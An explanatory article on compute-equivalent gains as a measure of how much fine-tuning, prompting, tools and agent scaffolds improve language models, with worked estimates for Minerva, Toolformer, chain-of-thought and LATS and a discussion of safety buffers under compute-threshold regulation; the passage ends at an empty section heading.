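# Compute-equivalent gains as a measure of what post-training contributes

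## What a compute-equivalent gain is and how it is calculated

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much a technique improves an AI model. It is expressed as a multiple of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A technique with a CEG of 5 on a test raises the model's score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Researchers apply the measure mostly to language models.

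Developers first pretrain a language model, which usually takes most of the compute. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of mostly human text. The result is a base model. All later training is post-training. It includes fine-tuning on a comparatively small set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Developers can also get better results without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) by rewording the prompt or building a scaffold, a program around the model that structures its calls, memory and tools.

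These later improvements can take very little compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed a range of them in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and estimated that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. A stage that uses so little compute may still change a model substantially, so we need a unit for stating how large the change is.

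Test scores are a poor unit of progress, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a multiple-choice knowledge test may represent quite different amounts of it. Training compute looks more promising, since scaling research has found a strong relation between a model's training compute and its general abilities. It also suits forecasters who want a single number for all kinds of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines "effective training compute" as the raw computation that would have produced the same performance without any new algorithms, and estimates that it grew roughly ten million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4 when post-training enhancements are included.

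Post-training can change a model's capabilities or its dispositions. A capability is something the model can do when directed to. A disposition is what the model tends to do or prefer when it has several options, and its values, as far as its behaviour shows them, are dispositions. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but hardly ever do so. The CEG was developed to measure capability.

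### The definition

Davidson and colleagues use "post-training enhancement" for anything that improves a model after its initial training, prompts and scaffolds included. They calculate the CEG of an enhancement in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model with training compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p∗ of a model with the same training compute C, with the enhancement.
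3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p∗.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

This calculation requires training to be compute-optimal, meaning the developer has balanced model size against the quantity of data so that no run using less compute would have reached the same score. It also requires the extra compute in C′ to go into more training on the general pretraining text, since extra training on material chosen for the test would itself be an enhancement.

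Together, the conditions determine a baseline curve that relates pretraining compute to test score for models without the enhancement. An enhancement raises the score from p to p∗. The CEG is the distance along the compute axis between the points where the baseline curve reaches p and p∗.

Everything in the calculation except C′ is a direct measurement. C′ belongs to a model that, as a rule, nobody has trained.

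### Estimating the missing quantity

One method gives a lower bound on the CEG. The researcher looks for a published result in which a smaller model with the enhancement outscored a larger model without it. If baseline performance rises with training compute, a plain model would need at least as much compute as the larger one to match the enhanced model, so the CEG is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. In one case that Davidson and colleagues collected, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (weights) wrote 100 solutions to each math word problem and submitted the one that a separately trained checker rated highest. It outscored the 175-billion-parameter version without the checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG exceeds 26 by an unknown margin.

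Where possible, the survey compares models with the same architecture and training method. If the enhanced model performs slightly worse than the larger one, the survey treats the compute ratio as a rough point estimate. If several pairs on the same test qualify, it normally uses the highest ratio. This gives the tightest bound when the gain is the same at every scale, but when the gain varies, it also selects the scale at which the enhancement looks best. Published results are biased in the same direction, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers are more likely to report a comparison with a much larger model when it makes their method look good.

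The other method is to fit a curve, P = f(C), to the scores of plain models at several scales and invert it to get C′ = f⁻¹(p∗). This gives a point estimate even if no plain model has scored as high as p∗, but the estimate is then only as accurate as the assumed shape of the curve.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies this procedure to loss (the error in predicting text, where lower is better) instead of a test score. It fits a power law to the baseline model's loss over the course of training, inverts the fit to find how many baseline training steps correspond to another model's loss, and divides that number by the number of steps the baseline was actually trained for. Because the fitted curve has no floor, any positive loss corresponds to a finite number of steps, including losses that the baseline never reached. If the curve had a floor, some of those losses might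 not correspond to any amount of training.

### The log-linear form

The simplest baseline curve for a test score is a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

P(C) = a + b log₁₀ C

Here b is the number of points that the plain model gains from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Suppose the enhancement adds d points at compute C. Then C′ has to satisfy

a + b log₁₀ C′ = a + b log₁₀ C + d

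The constant a drops out, which leaves log₁₀(C′/C) = d/b, and so

CEG = 10^(d/b)

Davidson and colleagues apply this relation to an experiment on checkers for mathematical solutions. Training the checker on human judgements of each reasoning step, instead of on the final answer alone, raised the score by about 8 points. With a checker trained on final answers alone, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 72%, against the smaller model's 52%. That is about 8.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the 8-point improvement is equivalent to about 8 times the pretraining compute (10^(8/8.7) ≈ 8).

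The formula behaves less calmly elsewhere. The numbers in the following table are invented. In every row the enhancement adds the same 10 points.

| Points the baseline gains per tenfold compute (b) | Points the enhancement adds (d) | CEG = 10^(d/b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 100,000 |
| −5 | 10 | 0.01 |

In the top row, pretraining raises the score effectively, and the enhancement is worth one tenfold increase in compute. In the middle row, pretraining hardly helps on this test, so matching the enhancement by pretraining alone would take five tenfold increases. In the bottom row, plain models get worse as they grow. The only plain model that scores 10 points higher has a hundredth of the compute, so the CEG is 0.01. That figure would ordinarily mean the enhancement had made the model worse, but here the model improved by 10 points.

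The formula gives meaningless results when the baseline is nearly flat. With d still at 10, a slope of 0.1 gives a CEG of 10^100 and a slope of −0.1 gives 10^−100, yet no one could distinguish those two baselines with a test of realistic length. Ordinary measurement error also distorts the CEG at much steeper slopes. If the true slope is 2 but the estimate is off by up to half a point in either direction, the CEG ranges from 10,000 to about 4.6 million. With a true slope of 10, the same error changes the CEG only to between about 9 and 11.

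A CEG depends on the baseline as much as on the enhancement. A very large CEG may mean that the technique is powerful or that additional pretraining does almost nothing for performance on the test, and you can't tell which from the number alone. Davidson and colleagues give the same warning, and add that if no model can do a task without the enhancement, as with many tasks for scaffolded agents, C′ does not exist and the CEG is meaningless.

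According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), across model families, the accuracy of base models often fails to rise steadily with pretraining compute, whereas the best scores attainable after post-training rise much more consistently. This irregularity matters because calculating a CEG for post-training requires the base-model curve.

### Family, test and scale

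A CEG therefore depends on the model family, the test and the scale. The family matters because scores rise with compute at different rates in different families. If the larger models in a family were trained on too little data for their size, the baseline curve is flatter than it should be and the CEG comes out too high. The CEG can also vary widely between tests. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, has a CEG above 20 on factual questions and about 1 on translation.

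An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes an improvement in algorithms or data as shifting the curve of capability against compute to the left, so that each level of capability takes less compute to reach. If the old and new curves are parallel, the compute needed falls by the same factor at every level. If the new curve is steeper, the factor grows with compute.

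When the factor varies, the CEG depends on which model the calculation starts from. The four steps above start from the enhanced model and find how much more compute a plain model would need to match it. The alternative is to start from the plain model and find how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, switches between the two within two sentences, defining the gain by the additional compute that models without an improvement would need and then explaining a CEG of 2 as the same loss for half the compute. This is harmless if the curves are parallel. Otherwise the two versions give different numbers, because they measure the gap between the curves at different heights.

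The clearest data on this come from pretraining. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single multiplier with a CEG function f(C), defined so that the old algorithm with compute C and the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) perform equally well. This is the backward version, compute saved. They then trained small models of two architectures at a range of sizes: the LSTM, a design that language modellers favoured before 2017, and the Transformer, which displaced it. At a loss of 5.3 the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM. At the harder target of 4.4 it needed 26 times less. (A revised version of the paper raises the first of those figures to 7.9.)

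The fitted curves in the revised version show where the growth comes from. Above a floor of 1.9, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the part of the loss that no model can remove, the fits are:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

If we set the LSTM's loss at compute C equal to the Transformer's loss at compute C/f(C) and solve for the gain f(C), we find that it is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or roughly C^0.28. The gain therefore nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

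The same fits show how much the two definitions can differ. An LSTM with 10^17 operations reaches a loss of about 2.88 above the floor, and a Transformer reaches the same loss with about 7.4 × 10^15, or 14 times fewer. A Transformer with 10^17 operations reaches about 2.26 above the floor, and an LSTM would need about 3.7 × 10^18 to match it, or 37 times as many. Both 14 and 37 are correct CEGs for the Transformer at 10^17 operations. The evidence for 37, the forward CEG, is weaker because it depends on the baseline's performance at a compute level above the one in question, and the LSTM experiments did not go that far. Forward CEGs for the largest existing models necessarily have this problem.

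A sensitivity check in the revised paper shows how quickly such extrapolations become unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the innovations they studied produced a combined gain of 3,360 times at 2023 compute budgets. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the fitted loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI had already objected in its essay that the original paper extended its curves about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments.

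The choice of baseline can determine whether the CEG grows over time. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. They credit that design with a constant factor of about 2 over an ordinary Transformer, so the CEG does not grow against that baseline. It grows by about 63% a year when the same models are compared with an LSTM, simply because their training budgets grow.

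One also can't safely multiply CEGs together. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four refinements of the Transformer one at a time, the separate gains multiplied to a factor of about 3.5, but undoing all four at once gave a factor of only 1.33. Davidson and colleagues suspect similar diminishing returns when developers combine several post-training enhancements on one task, though they had too little data to check.

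Nobody has yet drawn curves of this quality for post-training. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that no existing work supplies a clean function from compute to CEG for reasoning reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for correct final answers after it has written out a chain of thought. There is reason to expect the gain to depend on scale, because a model that almost never solves a problem produces almost no correct answers for training to reinforce, so the method may do little below a certain model size. But the evidence is suggestive at best, and most published CEGs for post-training were measured at a single scale.

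### Capability and disposition

Calculating a compute-equivalent gain assumes a score on which higher is better. That assumption is reasonable for capabilities but generally not for dispositions, which the research literature often calls propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do.

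Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the contrast into mathematics. In the standard model of a capability, the probability of success on a test item is an S-shaped function of the system's ability θ, σ(s(θ − k)), where k is the difficulty of the item, s sets how sharp the transition is, and σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such functions:

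σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ))

Apart from a scaling factor, this formula gives a hill-shaped curve. Success is likely when the propensity θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and becomes less likely the further θ is outside that range. If u goes to infinity, so that no propensity is too high, the right-hand factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary capability model.

Their example of a bias between colours shows what the limits mean. A system has to choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, the preference has to be strong to have that effect. The arithmetic is trivial in both cases, so a system that chooses wrongly does so because of its preference. In tests on six families of language models, with each model pushed towards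 one end or the other of a propensity, estimates of capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. An ordinary test score can therefore reflect both capability and propensity.

Davidson and colleagues mostly used tests of capabilities. One of their reasons for excluding a test was that it measured fairness, alignment, safety or something else "less related to capabilities". The hill shape suggests another reason for caution, because models on opposite slopes can have the same score. For example, a test of decisions under risk might deduct points for both recklessness and extreme timidity. Post-training could move a model from one to the other without changing its score. In the formula, d would then be zero and the CEG would be 1, which means no gain.

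## Fine-tuning for mathematics: Minerva and the 2023 survey

For the 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for fourteen post-training enhancements and, where the data allowed, converted the improvement into a CEG. They ran no experiments of their own. The enhancements fall into five types: prompting, scaffolding, tools, solution choice and data. Tool enhancements teach a model to use external tools, such as a web browser. With solution choice, the model produces many answers and a procedure picks one to submit. Data enhancements supply better material for fine-tuning.

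Most of the CEGs were above 5, and many were above 20. In a summary for Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues give 5 to 30 as the typical range on relevant tests. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as pretraining, and in some cases less than 0.01%. Many of the enhancements did not raise the cost of running the model, but a few multiplied it by about 100.

Some fine-tuning methods produced large gains with little compute. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to browse the web from human demonstrations, has a CEG of about 13 on a question-answering test and used about 0.01% of the pretraining compute. Another group had models write programming puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that ran correctly. That gave a CEG above 22 with 0.04% of the pretraining compute, but the baseline was weak because the comparison models had no fine-tuning for programming. Orca, a small model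 that learned from the written explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, has a CEG of about 10 and used 2.5%. Orca's method needs a stronger model as a teacher, so it can't improve the best existing model. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but rather more in the overall picture.

### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. They prompted it to insert calls to tools into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls included. By the survey's estimate, this took about 10^19 operations, or roughly 0.1% of the 1.5 × 10^22 used for pretraining.

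GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer. Toolformer beat it on three sets of factual questions and scored more than twice as high on three sets of arithmetic word problems, so its CEG on those tasks is above 20. On general question answering, where Toolformer relied on a simple search engine, it scored below GPT-3 but above OPT-66B, which had about 7 times Toolformer's compute, so its CEG there is above 7.

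The survey also puts questions about dates in the "above 20" group, but that figure is doubtful. On questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago, Toolformer scored 27.3% and GPT-3 scored 0.8%. But plain GPT-J, without the calendar tool, scored 3.9%, so it was already ahead of the larger GPT-3. The tool plainly helped, but its benefit has no equivalent in pretraining compute, because no amount of pretraining can give a model today's date.

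Translation shows the opposite problem. The test put questions in six languages about a passage in English. Toolformer beat GPT-3 in five of the six, which read mechanically would again mean a CEG above 20, but plain GPT-J beat GPT-3 in all six. Davidson and colleagues therefore sensibly compare Toolformer with GPT-J instead and record no significant gain. Schick and colleagues found that access to the translator raised Toolformer's score in every language, but that fine-tuning on web text had lowered it in some of them. The CEG is about 1 because the benefit of the tool and the harm from the training partly cancelled out.

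### Minerva

Minerva is the survey's most extreme case of fine-tuning. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) further trained Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on mathematical web pages and scientific preprints. Standard procedures for cleaning web text often strip out mathematical symbols and formatting, but Lewkowycz and colleagues kept them so that formulas stayed intact. The training task was still next-token prediction, so only the choice of text differed from pretraining.

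Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning Minerva took about 10% as much compute as pretraining, based on the number of chips and how many days they ran. Measured in tokens, the proportion varied by model. All three PaLM models were pretrained on 780 billion tokens. The 8B Minerva was then trained on another 164 billion, or 21%, and the 540B Minerva on another 26 billion, or about 3%.

On MATH, a set of middle-school and high-school mathematics problems, the 8B Minerva scored 14.1% and the 540B PaLM scored 8.8%. The PaLM models were trained on the same number of tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to their size. A PaLM model without Minerva's fine-tuning would therefore need more than 67 times (540/8) the pretraining compute of the 8B model to match the 8B Minerva's score.

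The same bound holds narrowly on OCWCourses, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems. The 8B Minerva scored 7.7% and the 540B PaLM scored 7.1%, a difference of fewer than two problems. On the two easier tests, the 8B Minerva scored far below the 540B PaLM. Davidson and colleagues use the 62B Minerva for those tests. It scored slightly below the 540B PaLM on both, and they conclude that the CEG is below 9.

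The 2023 survey obtained point estimates of the CEG by fitting a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute. The table gives the scores in per cent, the slope of a least-squares line through the three PaLM results, and the survey's reported CEGs for the 8B model. GSM8k consists of school word problems, and MMLU-STEM of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics.

| Test | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | Minerva 8B | PaLM's gain per tenfold compute | CEG, fine-tuning | CEG, fine-tuning and majority voting |
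|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 14.1 | 4.0 | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 1.5 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 3.0 | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k | 4.1 | 33.0 | 56.5 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 22.0 | 39.1 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 20.1 | 5 | 12 |

Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's score by almost the same amount on MATH (12.6 points) and GSM8k (12.1 points). But the CEG is hundreds of times larger on MATH, because PaLM's score rose about seven times as fast with compute on GSM8k. On MATH, PaLM gained 4.0 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a 12.6-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(12.6/4.0), or about 1,400. The survey's figure is 1,700 because it is calculated from the fitted line, which is slightly below the 8B model's actual score.

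The GSM8k figure of 5 looks like an error. A gain of 12.1 points at a slope of 28.6 gives a CEG between 2 and 3. The other seven figures follow from the published scores to within roughly a tenth.

In majority voting, the model writes many solutions and submits the most common final answer. With 256 solutions per problem, the 8B Minerva reached 25.4% on MATH. The figure of 1,200,000 comes from this result. The extra points require a great deal of inference compute, which is the computation used when the model runs.

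### How far to believe the large figures

Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight line misdescribes how scores rise. There is good reason to agree, because the line rests on three models that span a factor of 67 in compute, and the estimate of 1,200,000 assumes that it holds for a further factor of about 18,000. The three points already bend upwards, since PaLM gained 2.9 points on MATH between the two smaller models and 4.4 between the two larger ones. Extending only the steeper upper part lowers the estimate to about 240,000, and it would fall further if the curve kept steepening. The bound of 67 is much safer because it needs no extrapolation.

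PaLM is also a poor basis for measuring these gains. Its smallest model was trained on about 90 tokens per parameter and its largest on fewer than 1.5. Davidson and colleagues describe the 540B model as undertrained for its size, which makes the CEGs too high. This inflates even the bound of 67, because the same compute could have produced a better score than the 540B model's. Selective reporting also raises the CEGs, since Minerva's developers were interested in mathematics.

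Memorisation is less of a worry than Minerva's training on mathematics from the web might suggest. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the training pages for 100 problems that the 62B model had solved confidently and found none. Changing the wording or numbers of twenty solved problems didn't consistently lower accuracy either. However, they found that about 8% of that model's correct answers on MATH rested on faulty reasoning, which the automatic scoring can't detect.

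Even with a perfect baseline, Minerva would have no single CEG. The survey's estimates for fine-tuning alone run from 5 to 1,700 across tests that all involve quantitative reasoning. The estimates also vary with model size. If we repeat the calculation for the larger Minerva models, the CEG on MATH rises to about 500,000 at 62B and 1.8 million at 540B, while the CEG on GSM8k is only about 1.1 at 540B. The MATH figures have the same problems with the straight line, and the 540B model had much less of the special training. Still, a forecaster who wanted one number for "fine-tuning on cleaned mathematical text" could justify widely different values.

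The gain may also shrink or disappear when developers combine methods. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that fine-tuning on MATH's training problems improved PaLM significantly but did not improve Minerva, apparently because Minerva's broader mathematical training had already supplied the benefit. The survey also covers AlphaCode, a programming system whose developers added six refinements to a one-billion-parameter model, one at a time. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but it fell slightly at three of the six steps.

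The GSM8k results, however, provide some evidence that CEGs from different methods can multiply. Fine-tuning alone raised the 540B model's score by 2.3 points, and majority voting alone raised it by 17.9. Together they raised it by 22 points, slightly more than the sum, and on a log-linear baseline, adding points is equivalent to multiplying CEGs. Whether the gains multiply seems to depend on whether the methods fix the same weakness.

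### Safety buffers and compute thresholds

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare gains on unlike tests, but also to address a problem in regulation. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release can only apply the enhancements it knows about, and someone may later find a better one and apply it for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. They therefore recommend treating test results as a lower bound and adding a "safety buffer" by starting protective measures at a capability level below the one thought dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

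Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, apply the idea to laws that single out models by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a buffer for future enhancements of about an order of magnitude in "equivalent pre-training compute". For example, if models trained with 10^26 operations were dangerous with today's enhancements, the threshold would be 10^25.

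They would count only pretraining compute towards the threshold, whereas the AI Act's recitals also include the compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. Including fine-tuning adds only 21% to the total for Minerva's 8B model, even though that model outperformed one with 67 times its pretraining compute on MATH. A tenfold buffer would cover the estimated gains on GSM8k and MMLU-STEM but fall far short on MATH.

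Heim and Koessler doubt that enhancements will let models skip whole generations of scaling, partly because some enhancements work better on larger models. The 8B Minerva did skip generations on MATH, but only in comparison with a model that lacked the enhancement, and the 540B Minerva scored 33.6%. Their argument is persuasive about which models will be the most capable overall. It is less reassuring about a fixed danger level in a narrow field, because a small model can reach that level even if larger ones remain ahead. Replacing raw compute with effective compute would include gains like these in the legal measure, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it because nobody has agreed which test to use or when in a model's life to apply it.

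A buffer also shrinks as post-training improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements add a factor of 3 a year, which would use up a tenfold buffer in about two years. In a forecasting note for SaferAI, which works on risk assessment for advanced models, Eli and Joel tried to estimate the trend from the survey's data and concluded that the data were insufficient. They had to guess many of the inputs and assume an "average task" that they admit is ill-defined. For risk assessment, they would prefer experiments on how enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of CEGs. Their preference seems right, given the spread in CEGs for Minerva alone.

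Companies have been slow to quantify the buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published safety policies, including how they allow for post-training enhancements. One policy received 25% on this point for a vague statement that the company incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, but it didn't give the size of any buffer. It also scored zero on a related criterion because it didn't tie the frequency of testing to growth in effective compute. The paper adds that the allowance should depend on the kind of model, since users of reasoning models can often obtain more capability by using more inference compute.

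## Prompting and agent scaffolds: gains with no change to the model

Toolformer and Minerva improved because further training changed their weights. Prompts and scaffolds require no additional training, although the model usually has to generate more text for each answer.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

A chain-of-thought prompt gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples, usually eight, in front of each question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer includes the sum, 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to say how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, and gave the correct answer, 9, when they showed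 the steps.

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. On problems that take a single step, it made almost no difference or lowered the score. In arithmetic, it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning steps.

The content of the reasoning steps evidently matters, since the extra inference compute does not explain the gain. When Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports no improvement from the same substitution on eight other tests.

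Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG from the PaLM results. On GSM8k and another set of word problems, chain of thought improved the 62B model more than moving to the 540B model did, which gives a CEG of about 9. The CEG was also about 9 on a task that involved judging whether sentences about sport are plausible. The highest CEG came from a symbolic task, writing the last letter of each word in a name ("ya" for Lady Gaga). On that task, chain of thought improved the 8B model more than moving to the 540B model did, so the CEG is above 67. Gains on the other arithmetic and common-sense tests were smaller. The length of the worked examples suggests that the prompt multiplies inference compute by up to 10.

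PaLM is as weak a baseline here as it was for Minerva. Davidson and colleagues therefore made another estimate using the models that Lanham and colleagues had tested at Anthropic, which were probably better trained. They drew a line through the 52B and 175B models' scores without chain of thought and found the model size at which the line reached the 52B model's score with chain of thought. Dividing that size by 52 billion gives the CEG, provided both models were trained on the same number of tokens. The table lists the results alongside the 175B model's scores.

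| Test | 175B, plain (%) | 175B, chain of thought (%) | CEG at 52B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.05 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 1.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 1.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88 | 90 | 1.5 |
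| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 1.4 |

Seven of the eight CEGs lie between 1.2 and 2, far below the PaLM figures. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the better-trained models and to the tests, which involve less mathematics and symbol manipulation, apart from AQuA. The baseline also differs, because Anthropic had already fine-tuned these models as assistants.

AQuA's 0.05 is a real example of the falling baseline in the earlier invented table, because the plain 175B model scored lower than the plain 52B model on this test. Extending the line through those two scores to the prompted score gives a smaller plain model, of 2.6 billion parameters (0.05 × 52 billion), and there is no reason to think that such a model would be better at algebra. Davidson and colleagues rightly call the figure meaningless. Chain of thought in fact raised the 175B model's score by 15 points. Without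 it, that model scored not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and a small difference between two models that close to chance may be noise.

Davidson and colleagues infer that the CEG on AQuA would be larger for larger models. That is a fair guess about how useful the prompt would be, but their formula could not show it, because when performance falls as compute rises, a bigger improvement gives a CEG even closer to zero.

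On HellaSwag, chain of thought lowered the 175B model's score by nearly 5 points, yet the CEG at 52B is 2. Either the prompt helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one, or it hurt both and the baseline score was falling with scale. In the second case, d and b are both negative, so their ratio is positive and the lower score appears as a gain.

The numbers in both sets of estimates are not very reliable, because they come from only two model sizes, and Davidson and colleagues' method requires at least three before fitting a line. The contrast between kinds of task is more believable. Lanham and colleagues also cut the written reasoning short to see whether the answer changed. With no reasoning left, the 175B model changed its answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the two ARC tests and OpenBookQA, where it evidently didn't need the steps much.

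The gain probably varies with model size as well. Models below 13B gained little or nothing from chain of thought on these tests. But the 13B model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175B model did on seven of the eight tests. A prompt may therefore be useless for a small model, useful for a larger one, and partly redundant once a model can answer directly.

### A scaffold that searches: LATS

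A scaffold can go further and organise many calls to the model. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, built one called LATS, which adapts a search method from game-playing programs. It keeps a tree of partial attempts. Each point in the tree is a state, which consists of the question, the actions so far and their results. The program can return to any earlier state by giving the model the old text again. One round runs as follows:

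1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root and moves at each level to the state with the highest value of V + w√(ln N_p / N). V estimates how promising the state is, N counts the visits to it, N_p counts the visits to the state above it, and w is a fixed weight. The square-root term favours branches that the search has seldom tried.
2. **Expansion.** The model proposes several next actions, usually five, and the program carries them out and records the results.
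3. **Evaluation.** The same model rates each new state. The program combines the rating with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action.
4. **Simulation.** The program continues from the best state until the attempt succeeds or fails.
5. **Backpropagation.** The outcome updates V for every state along the path.
6. **Reflection.** After a failure, the model writes down what went wrong, and the program adds this to later prompts.

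The search is simpler on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, because each action is already a complete program and needs no simulation step. The model writes its own tests, and a program's reward is the share of them it passes. The search runs for eight rounds with five programs in each, and the scaffold then submits the best program to the real tests. Davidson and colleagues count two model calls per program, one to write it and one to reflect on it. The search therefore uses 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times the inference compute of a single answer.

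With LATS, GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of the problems, while GPT-4 without a scaffold solved 80.1%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about 10 times as much compute to train, so the CEG is above 10. The margin is only about six problems, and the compute ratio comes from outside estimates because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. The result is still fairly clean because the agent had no outside help in judging its programs.

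The estimate for HotpotQA is much weaker. This test asks questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The best version of LATS got 71% right with GPT-3.5. ReAct, a simpler scaffold in which the model alternates between written thoughts and actions such as searches, got 32%. To convert the 39-point difference, Davidson and colleagues needed to know how fast scores rise with compute. They took the slope from Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, who had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with plain prompts and found scores of 22.4% and 37.2%. That is about 15 points for a roughly tenfold increase in compute, and so

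CEG = 10^(39/15) ≈ 400

Davidson and colleagues warn that the CEG estimate of 400 is very uncertain because it relies on a line through two points. Other rows of the same results would give different estimates. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 17 points with chain-of-thought prompts, which would give a CEG of about 200, and 10.6 points with ReAct, which would give about 4,800. The ReAct slope is arguably the right one, because the 32% baseline for LATS is itself a ReAct score. Even the estimate of 400 assumes that the line continues to 40 times GPT-4's training compute.

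The test conditions also favoured LATS. After each answer, the agent learned whether it was right, which is feedback few users could provide, and it could make up to 50 attempts at each question. The version that scored 71% answered from memory at first and searched only after that failed.

Repeated attempts alone don't explain the gain, however, since ReAct reached only 38% when Zhou and colleagues sampled it 50 times. A version of LATS built on ReAct alone scored 63%, but only 37% without the model's ratings of the states, so the scaffold's benefit depended heavily on the model's ability to judge its own partial work. If we measure the 71% against ReAct's 38%, the formula gives about 160 instead of 400.

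### Tasks that a bare model cannot attempt

A plain model can produce an answer on HumanEval and HotpotQA, but it can't on many agent tasks. The 2023 survey describes agents that explore Minecraft and save working programs for later use, and one that plans chemical syntheses and sends instructions to laboratory equipment. A model that only returns text scores zero on such tasks whatever its size, so there is no baseline curve from which to calculate a CEG.

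Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Researchers could look for more tests like HumanEval, on which bare models can compete with agents, though they expect to find these in only a few domains. The more promising option is to compare scaffolds with each other. A simple scaffold would be the baseline, and the CEG would be the extra pretraining compute that a model in the simple scaffold needs to match one in the better scaffold.

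Zhou and colleagues report some of the data needed to calculate a CEG. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description, GPT-3.5 scored 53.8 with ReAct and 75.9 with LATS. Converting this 22-point gain into a CEG would require ReAct scores from models with different amounts of pretraining, but they tested only GPT-3.5. The CEG would also be specific to the comparison with ReAct, and would be smaller if LATS were compared with a better scaffold.

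### One model, two harnesses

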